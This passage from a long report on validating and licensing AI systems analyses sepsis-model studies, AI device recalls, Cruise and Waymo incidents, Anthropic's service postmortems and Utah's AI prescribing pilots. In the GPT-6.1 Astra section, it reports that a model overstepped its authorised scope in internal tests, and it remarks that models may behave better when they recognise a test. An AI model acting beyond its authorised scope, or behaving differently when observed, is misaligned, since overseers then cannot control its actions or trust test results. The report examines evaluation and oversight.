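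The renewal clinic could do the same with last year's 20,000 requests, which would reflect its own mix of cases and include real scanned letters. But a replay becomes less realistic once the new system departs from what last year's doctor did. If it asks the patient a question the doctor didn't ask, the log contains no answer, and a simulated patient would have to supply one. Bean and colleagues' results are a reason to distrust such simulated answers. Last year's requests also can't include this year's new drugs. Doctors would still have to judge the system's answers, because what the clinic did last year wasn't always right.

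The best check on any such test is to write down a predicted failure rate before release and compare it with the actual rate afterward. If the replay suggests that the system skips the kidney check in 1% of requests, the clinic should find about 20 skipped checks in the first 2,000 requests, and chance alone would rarely produce fewer than 11 or more than 29. Finding 60 would show that the test had missed something about the work. Bean and colleagues made this kind of comparison in an experiment, where exam scores and simulations both poorly predicted results with people.

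Research on whether test results remain valid over time is still scarce. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating AI agents, published up to March 2026, by their main concern. Of these, 105 were mainly about the agent's behaviour and only 14 were mainly about whether evidence of its reliability stays valid over time. The imbalance is large, although a single reviewer screened the papers and the count doesn't measure their quality.

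### GPT-6.1 Astra

Unrealistic tests can still stop a release. In September 2026, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The problems with testing don't make this result easy to dismiss. A model that recognises a test is more likely to behave better in it than worse, so overstepping its authority there is a bad sign for how it will behave at work. This fits the general rule that failures are more informative than passes. The result also matters for the renewal system, because a narrow licence would require it to stay within an authorised scope.

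But OpenAI was both developer and examiner, and it made this decision against its own commercial interest. A licensing scheme can't count on every developer doing the same, which is a good argument for having an independent body run such tests. One shelved model also doesn't show how often tests of this kind miss a similar fault. Estimating that would require following the models that passed.

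## Records of approved AI systems in use

More than a thousand AI systems have passed some kind of check and been put into use. Evidence of how they performed comes from hospital data, recall notices, crash reports and developers' own accounts of what went wrong. These records cover performance in real work, the top level of Miller's pyramid, but they are incomplete. In most of the cases below, someone other than the developer first noticed the problem or made it public.

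### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic developed and validated the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News. The FDA had not reviewed the model, but hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Hospitals commonly start using such tools without testing them on their own patients.

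Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked Epic's sepsis scores against what happened in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

With the alert set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18%. It caught 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (33%) and missed the other 1,709. Flagging 18% of patients at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases. Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 hadn't received antibiotics in time, so they were the only ones the alert could have helped much.

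Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. The Michigan team discarded scores generated after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong by its own definition, but the definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. The examiners of the renewal system could make a similar mistake if they marked an answer right whenever it matched what the clinic's doctor had done.

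The figure of 0.63 is not the model's true accuracy either, because its accuracy varies from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version gave results from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, which is about as good as advertised.

Epic then rebuilt the model. The second version, released in November 2022, trains on each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits across four health systems (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

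| Health system | Area under the curve | Alert score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis | Septic patients with no usable score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

This time the results largely supported the developer's figures. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, and only Michigan fell slightly below that range. The new version also performed better than the old one at every site. Local conditions still mattered a lot. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's alert score of 35, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases.

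The last column excludes patients who became septic before the model could score them reliably. The study left them out because the model can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, the remaining patients made up 70% of all septic patients, and the model caught 60% of them, or only 42% of the total. Emergency doctors may well have recognised many of the others without help.

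The alerts were also live during the study. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the researchers identified sepsis partly from those orders, so some predictions could have been counted as correct because of the alerts themselves. Sepsis rates didn't change when hospitals switched versions, which suggests this effect was small. The study wasn't designed to show whether the model saves lives.

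By Epic's count, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and almost three years after Epic released a better model. A licence with an expiry date would at least have forced someone to decide whether these hospitals should keep using the first version.

### Recalls of AI medical devices

Devices that go through the FDA leave a more formal record, because the agency publishes recalls. A recall can mean taking a product off the market, but for software it often means a patch or a warning to users. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%) a total of 182 times, and 109 of those recalls concerned wrong diagnoses or measurements.

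About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the share for all devices that took the same route to market. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the agency couldn't confirm the study's numbers.

AI devices seem most likely to be recalled in their first year. Lee and colleagues estimated how long devices go without a recall, using a method that accounts for many devices being too new to have had a late one. About 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. For devices that got through the first year without one, the risk works out at about 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that. The higher risk in the first year is an argument for short initial licences and close supervision at the start.

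Nearly all the devices reached the market by the equivalence route, which doesn't require a prospective test on patients. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation, after adjusting for the type of company, the specialty and the year of clearance. If 4% of devices with reported validation were recalled, for example, about 10% of similar devices without reported validation would be recalled.

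A newer count makes the link between clinical testing and recalls look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that manufacturers had recalled 43, half of them within 458 days. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for devices with one. But the rate was also higher for products that combine software with hardware (12.1%) than for software alone (2.1%), and these two groups differ in other ways too.

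Ren and colleagues then estimated the risk for one typical device, a radiology product with hardware and no reported problems. Its estimated chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, but both figures are so uncertain that there might be no difference. These studies don't establish how much testing a device on patients helps prevent recalls, though it would be surprising if it didn't help. A company that skips clinical testing may also be careless in other ways, which could explain some of the recalls.

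Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too fast. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units to more hospitals, so more people can find the faults.

A clinical performance study is also a fairly low standard, because it usually measures accuracy rather than whether patients do better. An analysis by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices for clinical effectiveness, and that only 2.5% of the devices had any link to a registered prospective trial (reported in HealthDay, 2026).

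It is hard to tell who noticed most of these faults. Ren and colleagues searched the FDA's database of adverse events and the safety notices of 18 European countries, and 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither. The researchers matched reports by product and company name, so they may have missed some. If they didn't, the manufacturers presumably found the faults in those 22 devices themselves or heard about them privately, and anyone watching the public databases would have had no warning.

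### Cruise

In August 2023, California's utilities regulator allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge passengers for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Cruise, which General Motors owned, also held permits from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). To get these, a company had to certify that it had tested its cars and judged them safe for the places where they would drive. The city wanted more than this certification and had asked the utilities regulator to set safety requirements before authorising the expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Later that month, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV halved the company's permitted fleet of 300 cars, according to NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023).

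On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Then it tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers later found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is usually sensible after a minor side impact.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, 22 days after the collision. According to IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California*, the DMV's main grounds were that the cars weren't safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said Cruise had shown officials a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shared the full video promptly. An outside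 law firm later found that Cruise's staff had tried to play the whole recording over a poor connection but hadn't told the officials about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report with federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

The suspension shows that a regulator can stop a system quickly. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that the DMV can act immediately when it finds an unreasonable risk and that a suspension has no set length. Cruise soon stopped its driverless cars in other states too, and General Motors gave up on the taxi service at the end of 2024. But the regulator depended on the company for the evidence, and the cars might have kept driving if nobody else had seen the rest of the recording.

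Testing before release would probably not have found this fault. When Cruise recalled the software from 950 cars in November 2023, it estimated that a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. By the rule of three, ruling out even the higher rate would take 30 million miles without such a collision. A simulation could have included a pedestrian under the car, but only if an engineer had thought to add one.

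### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in the US must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children on or off. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's driverless cars passing buses that had their signs out. The school district counted at least 19 incidents that school year. At the time, Texas required no permit specific to driverless cars, so the main check before the cars were put into use had been Waymo's own safety case.

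US road-safety regulators had opened an inquiry in October, after someone filmed a Waymo car passing a stopped bus in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November, but the district recorded at least five more violations after the company said it had addressed the problem. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo declined. In December the company issued a formal recall of about 3,000 cars, which consisted of the update it had already installed. The violations continued, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, opened its own investigation.

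None of these cars hit a child, so the violations don't appear in any crash statistics. They resemble a skipped kidney check, which is usually harmless but sometimes does great harm. Without bus cameras that Waymo didn't control, the school district couldn't have shown that the fix had failed.

The same company's 82% reduction in injury crashes is some of the best evidence that a permitted system can do well. In an earlier peer-reviewed comparison covering 56.7 million miles, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

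This comparison is more trustworthy than a count of incidents, partly because it includes the miles driven without one. The human crash rate is still open to question because drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police, and one federal estimate is that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo's benchmark raises the human rate to allow for this underreporting. Without that correction, an 82% reduction would shrink to about 74%, which is still large.

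The miles also come from many versions of the software, but the injury crash rate has stayed well below that of human drivers through years of updates, which is some evidence that Waymo's process for releasing updates works. The school bus violations are consistent with this, because a system can be much safer than people overall and still repeatedly break one important rule in every car that runs the same software.

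### How a service can get worse while the model stays the same

Companies that sell general-purpose language models don't usually need a permit, and the main check before release is their own testing. In August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's model, began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three faults in the servers that run the model. In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code, a product that uses the same company's models to write software. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blamed three changes to the product. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights were unaffected. None of the six changes altered the trained network:

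| Change | Effect | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long inputs | Worse answers | 5 August to 4 September 2025, with the last fixes by 18 September |
| A wrong setting on one type of chip | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 25 August to 2 September 2025 |
| New code for choosing the next word set off a hidden bug | The likeliest word sometimes dropped out | Late August to 4–12 September 2025 |
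| A lower default for how long the model reasons | Faster but less capable answers | 4 March to 7 April 2026 |
| A bug deleted earlier reasoning on every turn | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | 26 March to 10 April 2026 |
| A new instruction limited the length of answers | Worse code | 16 to 20 April 2026 |

The third fault surfaced in August, when Anthropic's engineers removed a workaround they had added in December 2024 after finding that the most likely next word sometimes disappeared. They thought they had fixed the cause, but removing the workaround exposed a deeper bug that it had masked. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

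The share of requests sent to the wrong servers also depended on which service a customer used. At the worst hour, on 31 August, it was 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service. The peak was 0.18% on Amazon's service and below 0.0004% on Google's. A certificate for "Claude Sonnet 4" would have covered all three services. Once a request went to a wrong server, later messages in the same conversation tended to go there too, so a few users got much more than their share of bad answers.

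Suppose the renewal clinic had been renting this model and had sent it five requests with known answers every morning. At the initial error rate of 0.8%, the chance that at least one of these 120 test requests would have gone to the wrong server before 29 August is about 62%, and the model might still have answered that request correctly. A small daily check is good for detecting that the laboratory server is down, but poor for detecting a fault that affects one request in 125.

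Anthropic's own tests missed the problems on both occasions. In 2025 this was partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes, and partly because privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. In 2026 human reviewers and automated tests missed the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, as did the company's own staff, who were mostly using a different build of the product. Several weeks of testing found no problem with the limit on answer length, but engineers later ran a broader set of tests, and one of them showed a 3% drop.

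Drops of that size are hard to detect. If a change reduces the share of benchmark tasks a model solves from 60% to 57%, a tester who uses separate tasks for each version needs about 4,200 tasks per version to have a good chance of noticing. The tester needs fewer if both versions run on the same tasks.

Users noticed first both times, but Anthropic took weeks to confirm that they were right, because it always receives some complaints. In 2026 it began investigating the reports in early March and explained them on 23 April. By then some customers had cancelled, and several told Fortune (2026) or wrote online that they felt "gaslit". Anthropic says that it never deliberately makes its models worse, and nothing in either account contradicts this. But it did deliberately reduce reasoning time, and its tests had predicted slightly lower quality in exchange for speed. Outsiders cannot check these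 accounts.

Programmers were well placed to notice because they read the output all day and can tell when code doesn't run. The renewal clinic's patients see only that a prescription has arrived, so if the system began to forget what was in the first prescriber's letters, the clinic might not hear about it for months.

How a clinic buys the model affects which faults it can experience. The faults in 2025 affected companies that connect their own software directly to the model, but the changes in 2026 didn't. The renewal system's developer could avoid problems like those in 2026 by writing its own instructions and settings, but it would still have to trust whoever runs the servers. Anthropic has since promised to test its live service continuously and to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's instructions. A certifier could reasonably require both, along with notice to the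 customer of any change to the servers or settings.

### What incident records leave out

Incident files contain only what somebody noticed and bothered to report. Suppose the renewal system makes 400 wrong decisions in a year. A pharmacist catches 150 of them and phones the clinic. Most of the others do no visible harm, and a few patients become ill for reasons that nobody connects with the prescription. Two reports reach the FDA. A second clinic uses a better system that makes 100 mistakes, but its staff are conscientious and file ten reports. A regulator who compared the files would suspend the second clinic's system, even though it makes fewer mistakes.

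Some failures are almost impossible to report. When Epic's first sepsis model gave a septic patient a low score, it sent no alert, and staff saw nothing unusual because it sent none for healthy patients either. Researchers found the 1,709 missed cases at Michigan only by going back through all the patients' records.

The reports that do arrive are hard to interpret. Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters investigation, found at least 1,401 reports to the FDA about AI devices between 2021 and October 2025, of which at least 115 mentioned software or algorithms. The FDA warns that such reports often lack detail, may describe the same event twice and can't establish the cause by themselves. At least 16 of the reports said that Medtronic's heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16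 and concluded that the device had missed only one of these events, but it declined to fully explain each of the others.

The investigation's main example is TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. In the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI, the FDA received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries. In the roughly four years after, it received at least 100, including reports of at least ten injuries. Two patients who had strokes have sued. TruDi's owner says no credible evidence links the AI to the injuries.

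The yearly number of reports rose about ninefold. The reports don't include the number of operations, so nobody can tell from them how much the rate per operation changed. It would have stayed about the same if surgeons were also using TruDi nine times as often, but more than quadrupled if use only doubled. Even a real increase in the rate might have other causes, such as less experienced surgeons starting to use the device, or more reporting once people had heard about the lawsuits.

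These files also omit successes. No doctor files a report when the renewal system finds the kidney result on page forty and refuses a dangerous prescription. A recall database would list the system's failures but not the patients it had protected, so a regulator could withdraw a system that was doing more good than harm. Voluntary disclosure causes a related problem. Anthropic published detailed accounts of its faults, so a developer that published nothing would appear to have a better record.

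Waymo's mileage and the Michigan study avoid most of these problems because they cover all the work, not just the cases that drew complaints. The Michigan team could do this because the hospital had kept every patient's scores and knew which patients later developed sepsis. A clinic that stores only the renewals someone has questioned would have nothing to compare them with.

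## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

According to Medical Economics (2026), Utah officials call their agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup, the first state-approved programme that lets an AI system legally take part in prescription renewal decisions. In the first phase, doctors check every renewal, so the trial can record all of the system's work instead of just the cases that drew complaints. But these doctors work for Doctronic, and they judge each renewal on the information that the AI has collected.

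### The waiver and the drug list

In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can waive state rules for one company, one product and one set of tasks, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. A waiver lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice. The agency that normally enforces the rules must also sign the waiver, and for medicine that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main purpose is to gather evidence on whether the rules should change, and a waiver isn't an endorsement of the product.

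The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out Doctronic's terms. All three parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the state announced the programme on 6 January 2026. Under the agreement, Doctronic's system may authorise renewals for Utah residents, and the Division won't treat this as unlicensed practice or discipline a Doctronic clinician merely for being the named prescriber. Federal law still applies, and patients can still sue.

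The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, blood-pressure pills, inhalers, antidepressants, birth control, vitamins and laxatives. It left out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. The office also says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but that is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of several blood thinners and metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office itself considers kidney test results relevant.

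### From identity check to renewal

A request goes through these steps:

1. The patient opens a free account, and an outside service verifies their identity.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug and dose and matches the name. If it can't, the request ends there.
3. The system searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it refers the case to a doctor.
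4. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
5. The system applies clinical guidelines to the answers. It then either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of the company's doctors.

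The weakest part of this process is the information available to the system. Surescripts shows what pharmacies dispensed, but not laboratory results, diagnoses or specialists' letters. The hypothetical clinic's system might overlook a kidney result on page forty of a patient's record, whereas Doctronic's system may not have the record at all. It then depends on the patient to mention the result, and Bean and colleagues found that people often leave out important facts.

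In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy decided against requiring access to patients' medical records. Instead, Doctronic would have to encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note the reason if they declined. The office argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the people the service is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that many existing renewals are based on little information, such as those a covering doctor approves from a queue or a telehealth company issues to a new patient.

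These comparisons are fair, and it would be odd to hold software to a much higher standard than a doctor working through a queue. But the office also concedes that a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment, because the doctor needs to know what has changed. An emergency doctor who lacks the record can at least examine the patient.

### The 99.2% match

When the programme launched, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations that the company released in July 2025. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan "aligned" in 99.2%. Both of Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study. AP reported in July 2026 that the study was still the only publication about the technology and that nobody independent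 had reviewed it.

The agreement repeats the 99.2% without defining "aligned", but the two percentages give some idea of how strict the standard was. The diagnoses differed in about 95 cases, while the treatment plans failed to align in only four. So in at least 91 cases, the plans counted as a match even though the system and the clinician gave different leading diagnoses. This can be reasonable, because a patient with a cold and a patient with mild flu may both need rest and fluids, but it means that treatment plans matched much more easily than diagnoses did.

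Doctronic and the clinician could also agree and both be wrong. Where their diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged Doctronic's performance better in 36.1% of cases. In the rest, they judged the clinician's performance better or neither as better.

Even a flawless study of urgent care would be weak evidence about renewals. Urgent care mostly involves diagnosing new symptoms. In a renewal, the diagnosis and the drug are already settled, and the hard part is noticing a reason to stop the drug, such as failing kidneys or a stomach ulcer in someone on a blood thinner. The study didn't measure how often the system notices such reasons. Bressman told AP that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch, and that officials were mostly taking the company's word. Doctronic could have produced such data without putting any patient at risk by running its system on a few thousand old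 renewal requests.

### The phases of review

Under the original terms, doctors review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review all of them afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, and the cases the system referred are analyzed quarterly. With a 5% sample, any particular mistake has a 95% chance of not being reviewed.

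Published accounts of the second phase differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes it as a check of 10% of cases, which would be far less than the agreement requires.

If every patient made one request and doctors found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate, by the rule of three, would be 1.2% after 250 patients and 0.24% after 1,250. The state later tightened the first threshold, so each group of medicines now advances only after 250 prescriptions in that group. This is an improvement because a good record with statins no longer lets the system renew blood thinners without prior review. But the groups may be too broad. The agreement's drug list has nine classes, and the class for blood thinners also contains aspirin. If the state uses those classes, the system could qualify mostly by renewing aspirin and then renew apixaban,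 a much riskier drug, without prior review.

Doctronic must report how often doctors agree with the AI, but the agreement states no rate that the system must reach to advance. According to the office's FAQ, a pilot ordinarily has to reach a set rate and cannot advance if it misses a benchmark. Without a published figure for Doctronic, officials could decide that the results were good enough after seeing them.

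No set number of errors or injuries automatically halts the programme. The office can end it at any time for any reason, and can cancel the agreement if Doctronic breaks the terms and has no adequate plan to fix the problem. Doctronic must send monthly reports and disclose complaints and any harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may never learn of a patient who bleeds internally and goes to a hospital with no connection to the company.

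### Results from the first five months

In May 2026 the state published results that came from Doctronic's own physicians. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| AI's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
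|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither approved without more information | 22 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was appropriate | 193 |
| Refer to a doctor | Referral was overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the AI's proposed renewals, and at least one of the two doctors agreed with 97%. The second figure is biased in the AI's favor because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could only raise the agreement rate. The second doctor overruled about two-thirds of the first doctor's objections, so these doctors evidently differ a lot. If a second doctor had also reviewed the 655 approved renewals and questioned 5% of them, that would have added 33 doubtful cases to the 22 that neither doctor agreed with.

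Both doctors also relied on the information the AI had gathered. If that information omitted a patient's hospital stay, the doctors might well approve the renewal too, and the case would count as agreement.

A system that renewed every prescription would have matched the doctors in 742 of the 1,000 cases, or 74%, assuming that they would have renewed the 87 overly cautious referrals. Doctronic's system matched the first doctor in 848 cases, or 85%. It clearly distinguishes easy requests from doubtful ones, but its 91% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds because doctors would renew most requests anyway.

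If the 3% that neither doctor approved count as failures, they also make the rule of three unusable, because it requires a record with no failures. In a review of 250 proposed renewals, 3% would be seven or eight, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be between 5% and 6% instead of 1.2%. At the observed rates, a system that handled 20,000 requests a year on its own would issue about 430 renewals that neither doctor would have approved without more information. Probably few of these would hurt anyone, since doctors ask for a laboratory result as a precaution and the result is often normal.

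The evidence on harm is reassuring but limited. About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying at most minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to break the system found possible vulnerabilities, but the office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office has since begun an independent review of the physicians' data.

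Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary referral. But a lower threshold would probably also let through more doubtful cases, so doctors should review a new batch of renewals before release.

### The licensing board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. They had learned of it only after it was running, and argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment of dose, side effects and interactions. Patients who renew without one, they said, may stay on outdated treatment for years. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave SAN the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a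 rash. The doctor then has to judge whether the drug is responsible.

The state rejected the board's recommendation the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a licensed physician reviewed every renewal. Officials invited the board to examine the data, but reminded it that its role is advisory and that it should make such recommendations in public meetings.

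The state's reply is a good argument against suspending the first phase, provided the doctors review each case closely. But it doesn't answer the board's objection to what follows, because the first phase is meant to justify removing that review. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone can't establish that the system is safe to work independently. It said an evaluation should also count the significant problems the system misses, its wrong approvals and denials, and any differences between groups of patients.

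The criticism changed the programme. The state removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. The May memorandum also proposed that patients taking certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before every renewal, see a doctor at about day 90 and have current laboratory results on file. The FAQ's answer about changes to the contract mentions the two removed drugs and the new thresholds, but not these safeguards. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the office, and outside evaluators will vet new proposals. The office said in Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) that it was also exploring a role for third-party auditors.

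The office also found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed all responsibility for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. Companies in the sandbox may no longer broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves.

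Nobody has settled whether the programme also needs the FDA's permission. Doctronic, unlike Bressman, regards the programme as a matter for the state, but Utah's waiver covers only state rules and so doesn't resolve the question. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell AP whether they had sought the FDA's permission. An FDA spokesperson said the agency had authorised no AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation. The programme is therefore running without federal approval or a federal order to stop.

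### Acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went further and let an AI system start treatment. Nolla Health's app scans the patient's face, scores the acne, combines the score with a medical history and chooses from eight creams and gels. The trial covers adults with mild to moderate acne. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that it excludes pills and, among others, patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes the stages of review, which resemble Doctronic's original ones:

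| | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor reviews each case before release | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Doctor reviews each case afterwards | Next 1,000 | Next 400, weekly |
| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |
| Upper bound after the first stage, if no errors | 1.2% | 3% |
| Upper bound after the second, if no errors | 0.24% | 0.6% |

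Nolla's system has a harder task than Doctronic's because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, yet it needs fewer cases to advance. The lower requirement is defensible because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A 3% error rate with acne cream is much less worrying than a 1% error rate with blood thinners. The remaining danger is that the system mistakes another rash for acne, so the reviewers should count missed diagnoses separately from poor choices of cream.

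The state also seems to have learned from the first trial. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews, and the company must report adverse events within 24 hours. Utah has also approved August AI, for refills of long-term medicines, and Expect Fitness, for pelvic-floor therapy. According to TechTarget, the Stanford scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Separate agreements for each company and task reduce this risk, as long as additions to an existing drug list get the same scrutiny. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs.

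### Missed medication, and what the trial should measure

Refusing or delaying a renewal can also hurt people. A patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills and waits three weeks for an appointment has a higher risk of stroke in the meantime. The office and Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle both cite an estimate that links missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year.

A renewal service could prevent only some of those deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, but that figure includes people who can't afford the drug, and faster renewal won't help them. Others stop because of side effects or forget. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of most non-controlled medicines, typically for 30 days, without reaching the prescriber. The state cites this rule as a precedent for renewing with limited information, but the rule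 also means that fewer patients need the AI service to avoid running out of pills.

The benefit therefore depends on what each user would have done otherwise. Someone with no doctor may gain months of treatment, while someone whose own doctor would have renewed the prescription within days gains a little convenience and may lose a useful check. The trial has no comparison group, and the office acknowledges that the people who choose the service may differ from other patients. If users take their pills more reliably than average, this could be because organised people are more likely to sign up. Randomly offering eligible patients either the AI service or a quick renewal by a doctor would give much clearer evidence of the service's effect.

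As designed, the trial can show how often the system completes a request, how often doctors agree with it and which drugs cause the most disagreement. It could reveal a common mistake fairly quickly but is unlikely to measure rare harm. If wrong renewals caused a serious bleed in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 29% chance of seeing none among the first 1,250 patients. If one or two did occur, they would be hard to distinguish from bleeds that happen anyway.

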